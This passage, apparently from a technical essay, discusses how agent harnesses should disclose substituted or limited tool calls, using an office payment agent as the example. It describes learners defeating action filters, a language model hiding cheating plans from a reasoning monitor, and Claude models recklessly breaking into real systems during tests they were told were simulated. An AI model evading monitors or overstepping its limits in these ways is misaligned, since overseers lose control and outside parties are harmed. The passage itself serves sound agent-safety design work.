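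These results don't support keeping the executed action from a learning agent. The agents that ignored the supervisor used a record of the executed actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that if Q-learning recorded the original action instead, it could treat the change as part of how the world works and learn to account for it. In the office, a training program might give an agent a low reward whenever it requested 5,000 euros and the hook paid 1,000. If the program recorded only the request, the agent could learn from the rewards alone, without being told of the change, that large requests bring low rewards and several small ones bring higher rewards.

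Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of keeping a learning controller safe. They used two standard control problems, balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a small drone. With action replacement, a safe action that may have nothing to do with the original takes the place of an unsafe one. Action masking lets the controller choose only from safe actions. Action projection finds the closest safe action ã to the original action a:

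ã = arg min dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

The function φ equals 1 if a check has verified that the candidate action â is safe in state s. Lowering a payment from 5,000 euros to 1,000 is a projection, because 1,000 is the nearest permitted amount.

All three methods kept the controllers safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. The penalty is a way of telling the learner that its action was unacceptable, so a form of disclosure helped in these tests.

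The penalty probably worked because the safety check was exact, so the controller could avoid the penalty only by choosing safe actions. By contrast, the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's game could be fooled. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions. A developer training an office agent could therefore safely penalise payments above a fixed limit, but penalising whatever a fallible filter flags might teach the agent to fool the filter.

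Both studies predate today's tool-using agents and used much simpler learners, but later work found similar evasion in a language model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and often cheated anyway. They didn't test substituted tool calls, so it remains uncertain how a language model responds to those during training.

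### When agents doubt what is real

If an agent learns that some of its receipts are false, it has reason to doubt the others. Suppose it knows that one in five of the actions reported as successful was a dry run, but not which ones. It should be only 80% confident in each receipt. For a job with ten independent actions, the chance that all of them happened is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The agent would have to check every action or accept a high risk of error. If the harness labelled each dry run, the agent could trust every unlabelled receipt.

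An agent may also make the opposite mistake and treat real actions as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

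The incidents show that a false statement about a model's surroundings can contribute to real harm, and that the model may keep acting on it despite contrary evidence. They don't show that routine dry runs make agents careless, because the models had been told explicitly that nothing was real, and no hook had replaced their calls. Testing that would require giving some agents a history of silent dry runs and others a history of labelled ones, then comparing how carefully they act on a live system.

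Operators can reduce this risk by never describing a live system as simulated and by naming the system in each receipt. A receipt such as "Ran on `customers_copy`" is better than a standing warning that some actions may not be real, because the warning gives the agent a reason to doubt every action.

In its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing the model in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to stage for real. An office has no such reason to hide a payment limit from an agent doing ordinary work. If operators regularly give agents false receipts, agents may distrust a true notice when it matters, such as a warning that a database is live.

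### Writing the notice

HTTP, the standard that browsers and web servers use to exchange data, has a precedent for telling a recipient that a message was changed. When a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the two, alters a server's successful response, it can change the status code from the usual 200 to 203. The recipient then knows that the request succeeded but the content differs from what the server sent.

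For the office, a code like this would be too brief because it doesn't describe the change. Software that treats every code in the 200s as an ordinary success would also miss it. The office agent needs the requested action, the executed action and what remains undone, in words:

```
Requested:  5,000 euros to Brandt for invoice 2231.
Executed:   1,000 euros to Brandt. The bank confirmed it at 10:14.
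Remaining:  4,000 euros, as of 10:14. The manager can approve this payment.
```

In Claude Code, `additionalContext` can put this text beside the tool's result. But a hook that runs before the payment doesn't yet know whether the bank will accept it. A more reliable arrangement uses two hooks, which can recognise the same call because Claude Code gives each one an ID:

1. Before the call, a hook saves the requested amount under the call's ID and lowers the payment.
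2. The payment tool runs.
3. If the tool succeeds, another hook receives the call's ID, the arguments sent to the tool and the result. It looks up the requested amount and writes the notice from what actually happened.

Claude Code runs a separate kind of hook when a tool fails, and that hook can put a notice beside the error. The notice should state whether any money moved, or that nobody knows yet, so that the agent doesn't immediately try again.

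The wording can determine whether the agent uses the notice. Anthropic advises developers to write this text as facts, not commands. If the text looks like a system command from an unexpected source, Claude may treat it as a planted instruction and show it to the user instead of using it. "The manager can approve this payment" is therefore safer than "SYSTEM: DO NOT PAY AGAIN". The forceful wording in the proposed LangChain fix could cause the same problem, although different models may respond differently.

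If a notice exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model only the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters, with no instruction to open the file. A migration hook that listed all 8,200 unchanged rows could easily push "Nothing has changed in the live database" out of the preview, so that sentence should come first.

A notice can also go out of date. When a user resumes a session, Claude Code replays the saved text and doesn't rerun the hook for earlier calls. If the manager pays the remaining 4,000 euros overnight and resumes the session in the morning, the agent's history still lists that amount as unpaid. This is why the example includes a time. The agent should also check the invoice's current balance before it requests another payment.

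The operator can explain the rule before the agent makes any calls. For information that never changes, Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads without running a script. The office could write: "The payment tool sends at most 1,000 euros. If a call requests more, the tool sends 1,000 and the receipt lists the rest." An agent that reads this can ask the manager to approve the full 5,000 euros before it sends anything. It can also predict what its call will do, which makes a hook much more like a safer action built into the tool.

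Even with advance notice in its standing instructions, the agent still needs an individual receipt. By the time it pays an invoice, those instructions may be hundreds of calls back in its history, and they can't include the balance of a particular invoice. The receipt can be short if the agent already has the general rule.

### Full, partial and delayed disclosure

An operator can choose how much to disclose, and when, separately for each substitution:

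| Disclosure | What the agent learns | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The requested and executed actions, what remains, and the rule | Payment limits, soft deletes, dry runs | It can help a hijacked agent get around a fallible filter |
| Partial | That the result is limited, but not the hidden data or the details of the check | Redacted files, filters for personal data | The notice itself can reveal a secret |
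| Delayed | The same facts, but only later | Temporary files, some security investigations | The agent may act on the false receipt first |

Full disclosure suits most of the office's rules because the agent can use the details and gains little by knowing the limit. For a personal data filter, partial disclosure is usually enough. A message such as "The email went out without some of the requested text" lets the agent report accurately without showing which words triggered the filter. A hijacked agent could still test different wordings, but the office can limit the number of attempts.

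Partial disclosure needs more care when the existence of data is secret. If the agent opens Lund's staff file and reads "One disciplinary record removed", it learns that Lund has a disciplinary record. Even "Some information removed" reveals this if the notice appears only on files with such records. The harness should attach "This view never includes disciplinary records" to every staff file. This works like Biskup and Weibert's extra refusals, because the agent gets the same message whether or not there is anything to hide. The sentence is also true of every file, unlike a false answer.

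The drawback is that the agent can't tell whether a particular result is complete. If the manager asks how many employees have a clean record, the agent has to say it can't tell from the files. If the manager is allowed to know, they can look it up themselves.

Telling the agent later is reasonable only if nothing important depends on the information in the meantime. When a hook puts temporary files in a sandbox folder, for example, a list of those files at the end of the job may be enough, provided the agent's later calls can still find them. Disclosing a smaller payment at the end of the job would be too late, because the agent may already have told Brandt that the full amount is on its way.

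In a security investigation, staff may want to keep an agent they suspect has been hijacked unaware that they are watching it. They would first need to move it to an isolated copy, where it can't send messages or money, and they would need to tell the manager immediately. They should also keep its session separate from ordinary work. If another agent later used the history as a record of what the office had done, it would treat all the false receipts as real.
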